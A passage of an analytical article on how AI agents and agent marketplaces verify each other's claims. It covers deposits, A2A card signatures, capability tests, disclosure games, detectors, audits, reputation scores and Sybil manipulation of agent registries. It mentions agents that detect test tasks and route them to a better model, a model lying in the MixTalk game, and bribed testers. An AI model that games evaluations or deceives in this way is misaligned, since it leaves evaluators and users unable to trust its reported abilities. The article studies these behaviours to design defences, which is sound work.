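How well this works depends heavily on detection. With a detection probability of p, the deposit must exceed 40(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of catching a false post | Deposit must exceed | Honest carrier's expected loss | Left from a booking worth 10 |
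|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 120 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 360 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 760 | 15.2 | −5.2 |

Below about 7%, any deposit large enough to deter false carriers also drives out honest ones. An operator with money to spend should usually improve its checks before raising the deposit. Reducing wrongful penalties also helps. At an error rate of 0.5%, the deposit of 760 would cost an honest carrier only 3.8 on average.

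The 2% has to include deposits lost through bad luck. If the board can't tell a truck that broke down from one that never existed, it will also keep the deposits of carriers whose trucks break down. At a deposit of 120, a carrier that loses it on more than 1 trip in 12 would be better off leaving the board.

The board also has to decide who gets a forfeited deposit. If the shipper gets all 120, it receives eight times as much when a truck fails to turn up as the 15 it gains from a good booking, so it may be tempted to claim falsely that a truck never came. Compensating the shipper only for its losses would remove most of this temptation.

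### Rich attackers and poor newcomers

A rich false carrier can afford a deposit of 120, but it still loses money on average with each false post. Wealth matters more when the attacker wants something other than the shipper's payment. A competing board, for example, might gain 200 from each undetected false post because shippers lose faith in this one. Deterring it would take a deposit above 0.75 × 200 / 0.25 = 600, which would cost honest carriers an average of 12 per post, more than they earn, so a deposit cannot stop such an attacker unless the board gets better at detection.

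Each deposit must also cover only one post. If a false carrier could make ten posts against a single deposit of 120, it would expect to take 10 × 30 = 300. Its chance of being caught at least once would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, so it would expect to lose 113 of the deposit and come out 187 ahead. A registration fee has the same defect, because a false carrier can spread it over many posts. With a deposit for each post, opening a hundred accounts also brings no discount.

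The deposit can also burden honest carriers. A newcomer with only 60 to spare can't post at all, however reliable it is, and an established firm with five half-empty trucks has to lock up 600. The board could let the newcomer borrow the deposit, but the lender would need some way to judge the newcomer's reliability.

A better remedy is to reduce what a false carrier can take. At a detection rate of 25%, the deposit must be more than three times the possible gain, so if the board limits a newcomer's advance payments to 20, a deposit just over 60 is enough. If the board holds the shipper's payment until the truck arrives, the gain from a false post falls close to zero, and so does the deposit needed. Reducing the gain won't help against an attacker who wants to damage the board.

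### The Trust Layer

Mittal proposes a wider scheme for AI agents, the Trust Layer, which would sit above protocols such as A2A and MCP. Providers would replace a list of skills with claims such as "91% correct on this benchmark, valid for 30 days", and cite evidence for them. Callers would test agents themselves or rely on independent testers, and keep track of past results. A provider could also stake money on a claim and lose it after a confirmed error. Each part is meant to make an exaggerated claim more expensive to maintain than an accurate one.

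If proving its ability costs a reliable provider c_H and faking the same proof costs an unreliable one c_H + c, Mittal shows that the types can separate only if

c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g,

where g is the gain from being taken for a reliable provider. With c_H = s, c = 2s and g = 40, this gives the same limits as the test jobs, 13.3 and 40. When proof costs a reliable provider nothing, this reduces to the condition c > g given earlier.

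Mittal assumes that honest and deceptive senders have the same gain, g, which is risky. On the freight board, the first condition would allow a cost to honest carriers of up to 40, but they leave once it exceeds 10. An operator needs to estimate each type's gain separately.

In Mittal's simulation of the scheme, unreliable providers are correct 55% of the time and reliable ones 92%, so g is 0.37. Half of the providers start out reliable, and each repeatedly decides whether to pay to become reliable and what to advertise. When callers accept claims without checking them, almost all providers stop paying within a few rounds, and callers get correct results about 55% of the time. With the Trust Layer and c set to 1.5 times g, 58% of providers pay to be reliable. Callers can now tell which providers are reliable, and they get correct results close to 92% of the time. Most of the exaggeration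 disappears abruptly as c rises past g.

These numbers are weak evidence about real agents. Mittal chose all the reliabilities and costs, ran no language model, and assumed that somebody always knows whether an answer is correct. The sudden change at c = g follows from the condition the simulation was built to illustrate. Mittal acknowledges this and presents building a real system as the next step.

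The same applies to the result for chains of agents, though the arithmetic is a useful warning. If five agents in a row each get their part right 55% of the time, the final answer is correct 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% of the time. If each agent is right 92% of the time and a check at each step catches half the errors, the figure is 0.96⁵ ≈ 82%. Agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes, so real chains can differ from both figures.

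Deposits are harder to apply to a language model than to a carrier. An agent that sincerely overrates itself doesn't expect to lose its stake, so the stake won't change what it claims. The company behind it can still respond by testing the agent before it makes another claim, but only if the company itself loses the money.

The independent testers need an incentive to be honest too. Mittal suggests that each tester post a bond, which goes to a harmed caller if a repeat test shows that the tester inflated the result. Suppose a provider offers a tester a bribe of 20, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody repeats the test. The tester keeps the bribe either way, so the bond has to exceed 200 to make refusing worthwhile.

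## What can verification establish about a claim?

A tester can confirm that 91% of an agent's answers are correct without learning who runs the agent or whether it has a truck available on Friday. A shipper's agent needs answers to five questions before booking, and a verification method that works for one may not help with the others.

| Question | What can answer it | What a false carrier can still do |
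|---|---|---|
| Who published the post? | A signature, with a key tied to a known organisation | Sign under a name of its own |
| Has anyone altered it? | The same signature | Post a lie that needs no altering |
| Is it current? | A timestamp, an expiry time or a fresh reply | Post a new lie |
| Can the agent do what it claims? | A test, or an attestation from someone who ran one | Pass, then take the money |
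| Is the content true? | Someone or something that observes the truck | Deceive or bribe the observer |

### How a signature works

A digital signature deals with the first two questions together:

1. The carrier creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. Its software reduces the post to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes completely if a single character of the post changes.
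3. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and sends this along with the post.
4. The shipper's agent computes the hash of the post it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

Signature verification fails if someone changed the message in transit or signed it with a different key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key, so a valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

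The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the signer and the verifier to convert an agent card to a standard form before computing its hash, because two programs may write the same card with different spacing or field order, which would change the hash. They leave out the signatures and some fields that hold only default values, sort the remaining fields and remove unnecessary spaces. A header on the signature names the algorithm and the key, and may give a web address where the client can fetch the public key.

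### What A2A requires

As of June 2026, the specification allowed providers to sign their cards but did not require it. It recommended, using the standards term "should", that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. But a client that did verify a signature was required to follow the steps above and forbidden to rely on an expired or revoked key.

The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the A2A toolkits already include functions for signing and checking. Developers still have to switch them on. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verifying are separate options, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A provider may therefore sign cards that no client checks.

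If signing is optional, someone who alters a card can delete its signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will not detect the change. Signatures protect a client only if it rejects unsigned cards, or at least keeps a record of which providers sign theirs.

A2A requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that clients check the server's certificate. These measures protect the agent card only while it travels from the server to the client. A signature stays with the card, so the client can still verify it when the card comes from a directory.

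### Tying a key to an organisation

A signature identifies a key, but the shipper's agent still has to find out whose key it is. The web address in the header doesn't prove who owns it, because the signer writes the header. A false carrier can call itself "Leeds Haulage", sign the card with its own private key and link to the matching public key on its own website, and the signature will pass verification.

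Clients therefore need rules about which keys to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists the decisions: which issuers to trust, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow, and how to handle revoked keys and cards. A client could accept only keys hosted on a web domain it already knows to be the firm's. The specification also allows it to keep its own list of known keys. An ordinary web certificate confirms only that its holder controls the domain name, and a false carrier can easily register a name that resembles the real firm's.

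Between strangers, somebody has to check more than the domain. The freight board's operator could check a carrier's company registration, transport licence and insurance, and sign a statement that a particular key belongs to that company. This statement is an identity credential, a form of *attestation*. An attestation is a signed statement by another party, or by trusted hardware (covered later), that something about an agent has been checked. A2A doesn't supply such a check by itself. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft from February, listed the lack of cryptographic verification of agent identity as a limitation of A2A implementations at the time.

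Signatures also depend on the private key staying secret. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide to automated checks on cards, includes a check for cards signed with a published test key. Anyone can look up the private half of such a key and use it to sign a card.

### Is the post still current?

Verifying a signature does not establish that the message is current. If a carrier signed "12 pallets free, Friday" last week, anybody can copy the post and publish it again this week, and the signature will still be valid when the shipper's agent checks it. The carrier can prevent this by including the date and an expiry time in the text it signs.

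How soon a post should expire depends on how fast it goes out of date. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that another customer takes the space. The probability that the post is still true is then 0.9 after one hour, 0.53 after six and 0.08 after a day. A one-hour expiry keeps most errors out, but the carrier has to sign 24 times as many posts as with a one-day expiry.

When even an hour is too long, the shipper's agent can send the carrier a random number and ask whether the space is still free. The carrier signs its answer together with the number. Since nobody knew the number beforehand, the answer can't have been recorded earlier.

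A2A's signing rules ban expired keys but include no timestamp or expiry time for the signature itself. An attacker could therefore serve a client an old card whose signature is still valid, such as one with an address the company has since given up. Every card has a version field, so a client that remembers the latest version it has seen can at least question an older one.

### A signed lie

Now suppose every post on the freight board carries a valid, recent signature and the operator has confirmed who owns each key. A false carrier can register a real company, obtain a credential and sign a post about a truck that doesn't exist. Both types of carrier send the same signal again, so a carrier with a valid signature still has a 0.8 chance of being reliable.

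The signatures still stop the false carrier from posting under an honest firm's name. They also provide the evidence an operator needs to keep a deposit or expel a carrier, because a carrier can't plausibly deny a post whose signature matches its key. But this evidence helps only after a shipper has been cheated, unless the prospect of being traced deters the false carrier from posting.

### Testing what an agent can do

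A shipper's agent can test a skill by setting tasks whose answers it knows. Suppose it sets ten tasks and requires nine correct answers. An agent that is right with probability p on each task passes with probability

p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p),

where the first term is the chance of ten correct answers and the second the chance of exactly nine. A good agent that is right 95% of the time passes with probability 0.91, and a poor one that is right 60% of the time with probability 0.05.

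If only a fifth of agents are good, the share of good agents among those that pass is

(0.2 × 0.91) / (0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%.

That is a large improvement on 20% for ten tasks. The remaining 17% come from the many poor agents that each have a small chance of getting lucky.

| Tasks | Pass mark | Good agents that pass | Poor agents that pass | Good agents among those passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
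| 10 | 8 | 99% | 17% | 60% |
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 96% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 0.4% | 98% |

Raising the pass mark from nine to ten rejects a third of the good agents that would have passed at nine. Doubling the number of tasks does better on every measure but takes twice the resources.

Retakes undermine the test, because a poor agent that may try 20 times has a 61% chance of passing at least once. The tester can respond by charging for each attempt. A poor agent needs about 22 attempts on average to pass and a good one about 1.1, so a charge of 2 per attempt costs them about 43 and 2.2 respectively. If passing is worth 40 to both, only the good agent can expect to gain from taking the test. A flat posting fee could not separate the two types this way, because both would pay the same amount.

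Tests of this kind suit skills that an agent can show on demand, such as translating a customs form. They are much weaker evidence that a carrier has a truck. The board can test whether a carrier's agent handles a booking request correctly, but a false carrier may also have excellent booking software.

### Agents that recognise the test

The calculation assumes an agent works as well for customers as for the tester. A provider can make this assumption false by detecting test tasks and sending them to a better, more expensive model. If providers do this for half of the poor agents, and those agents then pass as often as good ones, the share of good agents among those that pass falls from 83% to 32%.

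Testers should make tests look like ordinary work. They can send tasks from customers' accounts at irregular times, and avoid reusing tasks, since a provider can store the answers. The best tests are real tasks whose results somebody can check later, because a provider that does its best on all of them is doing what the customer wanted.

An agent can also change after passing, perhaps because its provider switched to a cheaper model. Occasional test tasks will reveal this. If the tester slips in one a day, an agent that has dropped to 60% accuracy will fail for the second time after five days on average, while one that is still right 95% of the time will take 40 days. Two failures within a week or so are a good reason to run the full test again.

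### Letting somebody else check

It would be wasteful for every shipper to test every carrier. An independent tester can test each carrier once and publish a signed attestation of the result. An attestation that reads only "certified reliable" is little more useful than the carrier's own advertising, so it should state what the tester checked, how, when, for which version of the agent and until when the result holds.

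An attestation can also cover facts that no message exchange could test. Suppose an inspector visits carriers' yards and approves 95% of reliable carriers and 10% of false ones. On a board where 80% of carriers are reliable, 97% of approved carriers will be reliable. But seeing a truck in the yard on Monday doesn't confirm a carrier's post about free space on Friday. That would require a more direct source, such as the truck's tracker and loading records.

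The shipper's agent also has to ask the five questions about the attestation. A signature shows which tester issued the attestation, but not whether the tester did the work or took a bribe. If two agents vouch only for each other, their attestations establish nothing.

### What silence reveals

Carriers with good evidence have a reason to publish it. Economists study this incentive in models of *verifiable disclosure*, where a sender may stay silent, but anything it discloses must be true.

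Suppose carriers fall into four equal groups that arrive on time for 95%, 80%, 65% and 50% of trips, and each carrier can prove its record at no cost. If nobody discloses, shippers assume the average, 72.5%. The carriers at 95% and 80% gain by publishing their records. Shippers then assume that a silent carrier is at 57.5%, the average of the other two groups, so the carriers at 65% publish as well. Only the worst group is still silent, so shippers can infer that a silent carrier is at 50%. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

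Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If publishing a record costs the equivalent of 10 percentage points of reputation, carriers at 65% would net only 55% by publishing, so they do better to stay silent and be taken for 57.5%. Unravelling also stops if some honest carriers have no records to show, perhaps because they are new, since shippers can't tell them from carriers with something to hide. An operator can encourage unravelling by making evidence cheap to provide and by marking missing fields clearly.

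### MixTalk: a few checks and many claims

In most descriptions, a reader can check only some of the claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle such descriptions.

The sender knows the values of 12 attributes, or 24 in the larger version, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them with tools but cannot check the rest. In a used-car listing, for example, the receiver could check whether the service record is complete but not how comfortable the ride is. The sender chooses which attributes to mention, gives a value for each and adds a short statement. The receiver may make two to four checks in the smaller version, or three to eight in the larger one, and then estimates every attribute.

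The sender pays for each claim and the receiver pays for each check, though some checks give unreliable results. The receiver earns more when its estimates are accurate. The sender wants accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. It loses its whole reward for the round if a perfectly reliable check contradicts one of its claims.

Five models played both roles in three settings: job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. Each pairing of a sender and a receiver played 90 rounds at each size. These are the average results for the small version:

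| Model | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Payoff as receiver | Payoff as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.47 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from five models. The pattern fits Kimi and Gemini, but GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles and GPT-5-mini did reasonably well in both.

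The receivers' accuracy hardly varies. A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus what it spent, so nearly all the difference in payoff between the best receiver and the worst comes from spending. GPT-4.1-mini judged senders about as well as the others did, but spent two to four times as much on checks. The same was true in the large version, where accuracy ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77. A board's operator could therefore limit how much an agent may spend on checking and see whether its decisions get worse.

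Senders gained little by lying. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims, though it left out about half of the attributes, weighted by importance, and it earned 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the best sender. Kimi lied freely about checkable attributes, which worked in the small version, but receivers caught it more often in the large version, where Grok overtook it. Gemini mostly said little and persuaded receivers least. The rankings changed little between the three settings.

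In the large version, the best model for each role depended on which model filled the other role, and no sender and receiver were best replies to each other. An operator therefore can't pick a model for screening posts once and expect it to remain the best choice as senders change.

Mahmud and colleagues also changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When the sender could claim anything and nothing was checked, false claims increased sharply and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver could see the true value of anything the sender mentioned, false claims nearly disappeared and the estimates were most accurate, but the sender left out more unfavourable information.

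Under unravelling, receivers should have punished those omissions by assuming the worst, but their behaviour in the main games suggests why this might not happen. When an attribute was missing in the large version, Gemini, Kimi and GPT-4.1-mini assumed on average almost exactly what they would have assumed before reading anything. That is partly reasonable, since claims cost money and an honest sender also leaves things out, but it lets a sender safely hide bad news by omitting it.

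Finally, the researchers tried to make Grok spend less on checks as a receiver. They told it how often the most successful receiver in each round had checked each kind of claim, and advised it to spend at most 1.25 times as much as those receivers had on average. In the large version, it spent 18.7% less on checks and its payoff rose by 6.5%. In the small version, its payoff rose by only 0.8%. Both gains may be overestimates, because the researchers reused the senders' original messages. A sender that learned which claims the receiver no longer checked would probably start lying about those.

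### When is an unreliable detector worth using?

Checks on the freight board will also make mistakes. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for a share β of false posts and, wrongly, for a share α of genuine ones. A shipper earns 15 from a genuine booking and loses 40 on a false one, so by refusing every post that sets off the alarm it avoids losses of 0.2β × 40 per post and gives up gains of 0.8α × 15. Refusing pays only if

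8β > 12α,

that is, if the false-alarm rate is less than two thirds of the detection rate. A detector that catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones raises the shipper's average gain from 4 per post to 10. One that catches 60% and flags 45% is worse than useless, and the shipper should ignore it.

This calculation treats senders' behaviour as fixed. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) lets the sender respond to the detector. In its game, the sender has one of two types and claims to have one of them, the detector may raise an alarm, and the receiver guesses the type. The sender always wants the guess to be wrong. The game becomes cheap talk if the detector raises alarms at random and verifiable disclosure if the detector is perfect.

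If one type is common enough, the receiver ignores the alarm and guesses that type every time. The detector changes its decisions only when the mixture is more even, and a better detector does so over a wider range of mixtures. In that range, if the receiver gains equally from recognising either type and the detection rate β is higher than the share of true reports that raise no alarm, the share of true reports is

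β / (α + β).

With a detection rate of β = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of α = 0.3, 75% of reports are true. With β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, the difference between the two rates is the same, but the formula no longer applies and only 25% of reports are true. A detector that catches more lies but raises more false alarms therefore makes senders more honest.

That honesty doesn't help the receiver directly. In Pawlick and colleagues' calculations, the receiver did equally well in both cases, because a receiver that knows most reports are false can allow for that. It did best with a detector that made both kinds of error equally often, though they did not prove this in general.

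### Why a deceiver may want a good detector

In the same model, the deceiver sometimes gains when the detector improves. Pawlick and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its network with *honeypots*, decoy computers that imitate real ones to attract attackers. The company is the deceiver, and the detector is the attacker's software for recognising decoys.

Suppose 10 of 100 computers are decoys. The attacker gains 15 by attacking a real computer and loses 22 by attacking a decoy. The company loses 100 from an attack on a real computer and gains information worth 10 from an attack on a decoy.

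If a detector is right 60% of the time, the chance that an alarm indicates a decoy is only 14%. The attacker therefore ignores the alarm and attacks everything, and the company loses 90 × 100 − 10 × 10 = 8,900.

With a detector that is right 95% of the time, an alarm means a 68% chance of a decoy, so the attacker now avoids any computer that sets off the alarm. This keeps it away from nearly all of the decoys, but also from the 5% of real computers that set off false alarms, and the company's expected loss falls to 8,545. The company gains because the attacker trusts its detector enough to be misled by its mistakes. A perfect detector would make no such mistakes, and the loss would rise to 9,000.

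This depends on decoys being rare and attacks on real computers being very harmful. When 40% of computers were decoys, the company did best when the attacker had the worst detector. A carrier that baits a rival with imaginary trucks could gain similarly if the rival bought a better detector and began to leave some genuine posts alone. Shippers face the opposite risk, because a detector they trust may lead them to reject honest carriers.

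### Occasional audits of stated reasons

Agents often give reasons for their proposals, and these reasons may also be cheap talk. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) suggests that agents state the important parts of their reasons as claims in fixed fields, which a receiver can audit at random. In what the paper calls an *Explanatory Equilibrium*, such reasons remain useful even though the receiver checks only some of them.

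If a false report brings the sender V when accepted and costs it a penalty L when detected, with detection probability p, then lying doesn't pay as long as

p(V + L) ≥ V − the extra cost of writing the false report.

Bańka and Chudziak print a plus sign before the last term, but the payoffs they define imply a minus. Without that term, the condition is the same as the one that set the deposit on the freight board.

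Bańka and Chudziak tested the idea with two agents running on GPT-4.1, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The trader could state its intent, its confidence and whether two measures of risk were within their limits. Without these statements, the manager approved at most 9% of permitted deals close to the limits. With them, it approved more than 96% of such deals, and fewer than 1% of all the deals it approved broke the rules.

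Most of that difference follows from the test's rules, under which the manager was to reject borderline deals that came without checkable claims. The audits had no measurable benefit. The two agents' combined payoff fell from 1.64 with no audits to 1.54 when the manager audited every deal, because audits cost money.

The results also don't show that the threat of an audit kept the trader honest. In one version, V was 2, L was 1 and the manager audited 30% of deals. The left side of the condition is then at most 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, well below 2, so lying should have been the better choice unless writing a false report reduced the trader's payoff by at least 1.1 more than writing a true one. Yet only 0.4% of approved deals broke the rules. The model was more honest than its incentives required, like the advisers that revealed more than theory predicts, and another model might not be.

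Bańka and Chudziak also report that checking one randomly chosen claim per audit was about as safe as checking all four. Full audits found an inconsistency 26% of the time. If a single claim was at fault in each case, the single-claim checks should have found it in about 6.5% of audits, but they found no inconsistencies. Some inconsistencies may be visible only when the auditor compares two claims, such as a stated intent to reduce risk and a measure that shows risk rising. A board that relies on spot checks should therefore check related claims together, such as a carrier's free space and its existing bookings.

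## How does reputation restrain false reports, and how is it manipulated?

A shipper that can't check a carrier's post before booking still finds out later whether the truck came. If the shipper remembers the result and tells other shippers, the carrier can lose future bookings by lying.

### When does future business deter a lie?

Suppose a carrier earns 10 from honest bookings in each period. In any period it could also take 40 for space it doesn't have, but shippers would then never book with it again. Its *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of 1 unit of income in the next period. A δ of 0.9 can reflect impatience, or a 10% chance that the carrier will close before then. If it stays honest, its bookings from the next period on are worth

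10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ / (1 − δ).

A lie costs the carrier this amount, so honesty pays if 10δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 40, or δ ≥ 0.8.

The carrier earns the 40 in addition to the 10 it earns honestly in that period. If the lie replaced the honest booking, the carrier would gain only 30, and the threshold would be 0.75. Poor detection raises the threshold. With the gain of 40, δ must be at least 0.89 if shippers trace only half of all lies to the carrier, and 0.94 if they trace a quarter.

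The false carrier has no truck, so it has no honest income to lose. Reputation won't deter its first lie, although it can warn other shippers afterwards. Reputation also won't deter a carrier whose owner plans to retire after Friday.

A good reputation can also make lying more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as an asset that an AI agent can build up and then cash in, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good record. If a carrier's honest income and the amount it could steal both double, the threshold stays at 0.8. But if its income doubles to 20 and customers pay far enough in advance that it could steal 160, the threshold rises to 0.89.

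### Turning a record into a score

The *beta score* is a simple way to summarise a record:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

A carrier with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, and a newcomer scores 0.5. The score is a shipper's estimate of the chance that the next outcome will be good, if the shipper initially considered every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Adding 1 to the good outcomes and 2 to the total keeps a short record from looking perfect, so one good trip gives 0.67 instead of 1.

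As before, a shipper should book only if the chance of a good outcome is above 0.73. The carrier at 0.75 is barely worth booking, and the newcomer is not. This is too harsh on newcomers if the operator knows that 8 in 10 of them are reliable. The operator could then add 4 to the number of good outcomes and 5 to the total, instead of 1 and 2, which would start newcomers at 0.8.

Very different records can produce the same score. Two good trips and no bad ones also give 0.75. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish a reputation's level from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it. A board can show both by publishing the counts next to the score.

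### EigenTrust

The beta score gives every report the same weight, whoever sent it. *EigenTrust* gives more weight to reports from agents that others trust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, introduced it for file-sharing networks, where it assigns each computer a single trust value based on its history of uploads. It works as follows:

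1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their sum, so that its trust in the others adds up to 1. Together, the agents' results form the trust matrix C.
3. The operator chooses some *pre-trusted* agents that it has good reason to believe are honest, and divides a total trust of 1 among them. This gives a list p.
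4. Starting from t = p, a program repeatedly replaces the list of trust values t with (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, until the values stop changing.

In the last step, every agent divides its current trust among the agents it trusts, in the proportions given by *C*. In each round, the operator sets aside a share *a* for the pre-trusted agents.

Suppose three carriers, A, B and C, sometimes hand loads to one another. Only A is pre-trusted, and a is 0.2.

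| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| From B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| From C | 1 | 0 | – |

At the start, A has all the trust. In the first round it passes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to B and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to C, and receives 0.2 from the operator. The values then settle down:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
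| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Final | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The final values rank the carriers, but they are not probabilities. C's 0.22 doesn't mean it turns up for 22% of its trips, so a shipper can't compare that value with the 0.73 probability it needs for a booking. EigenTrust also assumes that a carrier that delivers well will rate others accurately, but a trusted carrier may lie about a competitor or pass on bad data in good faith.

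### Starting again under a new name

A carrier with two bad trips and no good ones has a beta score of 0.25. If it registers again under another name, it starts at 0.5. Any carrier with more bad outcomes than good ones can raise its score this way, so few scores will stay below 0.5 for long. The carriers at 0.5 will include both honest newcomers and returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that this problem cannot be solved without disadvantaging honest newcomers. If shippers treat newcomers well, a cheat can come back as a newcomer and lose little. Shippers must therefore treat all newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this *paying dues*. They studied a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. In that setting,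 they proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues.

The dues can be high. Suppose δ is 0.9 and newcomers must carry trial loads at cost for n periods, with no payment in advance, before earning the usual 10. An established carrier's future bookings are worth 90, so a cheat that starts again loses 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). This exceeds the 40 it can steal only if n is at least 6. An honest newcomer waiting six periods loses about 47 of the 100 it would otherwise expect to earn. If δ were 0.8, no waiting period would be long enough, because at that threshold only permanent exclusion deters a lie.

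A fee of 45 for each new identity would have a similar effect. It would cost newcomers about as much as the trial loads, but the operator could spend the money on checks. It would also keep out honest carriers that expect to earn less than 45 on the board. If companies are expensive to set up, an identity credential that each company can obtain only once is better. Unlinkable pseudonyms would let a company use the credential without revealing its name to shippers.

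An agent that takes a new identity may lose customers and have to rebuild its reputation, even if the new account costs little to open. Gatta and colleagues count both as part of the cost of re-entry. An operator should therefore consider how soon a new account can attract valuable bookings, as well as the price of opening one.

### Sybil attacks and the evidence from a public registry

In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape a bad record. The carrier with a score of 0.25 could keep its name and register 26 false shippers that each report a good trip, which would raise its score to 27/30 = 0.9.

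In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such ratings in the registries of ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. Few of the 173,473 registered agents were usable, since only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

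| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

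The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests that one party controls the accounts but doesn't prove it, because a platform may fund accounts for many independent users. The shares in the table may therefore be too high. *AgentValve* (2026), which repeats these figures, calls the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns. The finding that the ratings lack supporting evidence is firmer, because it doesn't depend on who controls the accounts.

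The ratings are cheap to manipulate because the registry's own summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, an attacker would instead need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings. For an agent with ten ratings averaging 80, that is ten more to reach 90. But most agents have so few ratings that one more would still be enough for the median agent.

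The standard's designers didn't intend the plain average as a measure of trust. They tell users to choose which reviewers to count, but the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers don't exist yet. The scores also mix different units and scales. On Base, most of the values above 100 are revenues, and on Ethereum, some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 while others use 0 to 100 under the same label.

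The amounts at stake are small so far. The median payment volume per agent on Base was $0.70, which is about 259 times the cost of an attack but hardly worth the effort for a single agent. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that the manipulation cost anyone money.

They recommend that the registry use the median rating instead of the average, because an attacker would have to supply about half the ratings to control the median. They also recommend limiting each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times), counting accounts with a common source of funds together, and linking each rating to a payment or task.

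Linking ratings to payments protects less than it appears to, because a false carrier can book its own imaginary truck and pay itself, losing only the fees. If the freight board charges a commission of 2 per booking, however, the 26 false ratings cost 52, more than the 40 the carrier hopes to steal. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that influencing a score should cost more when more value depends on that score.

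### Praise from friends and complaints from rivals

Real companies can also agree to praise each other, which an identity check won't detect. In *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013) call this *ballot stuffing* and call giving unfairly low ratings *badmouthing*.

In the EigenTrust example, suppose carrier C and a fourth carrier, D, agree to give all their trust to each other, while A and B rate the others as before. The final values are 0.26 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.26 for D, so C overtakes A, the pre-trusted carrier. Without pre-trusted agents, the pair would end up with all the trust, because trust that reached them would never leave. If the operator raises a from 0.2 to 0.5, the pair's combined trust falls from 0.58 to 0.24, but the result depends much more on the operator's choice of A.

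C and D can do this only because A and B give C some trust to begin with. Without that, C and D would have no trust at all, however many accomplices joined them. The best defence is therefore to make the trust of honest agents hard to win, for instance by counting only completed bookings of some value.

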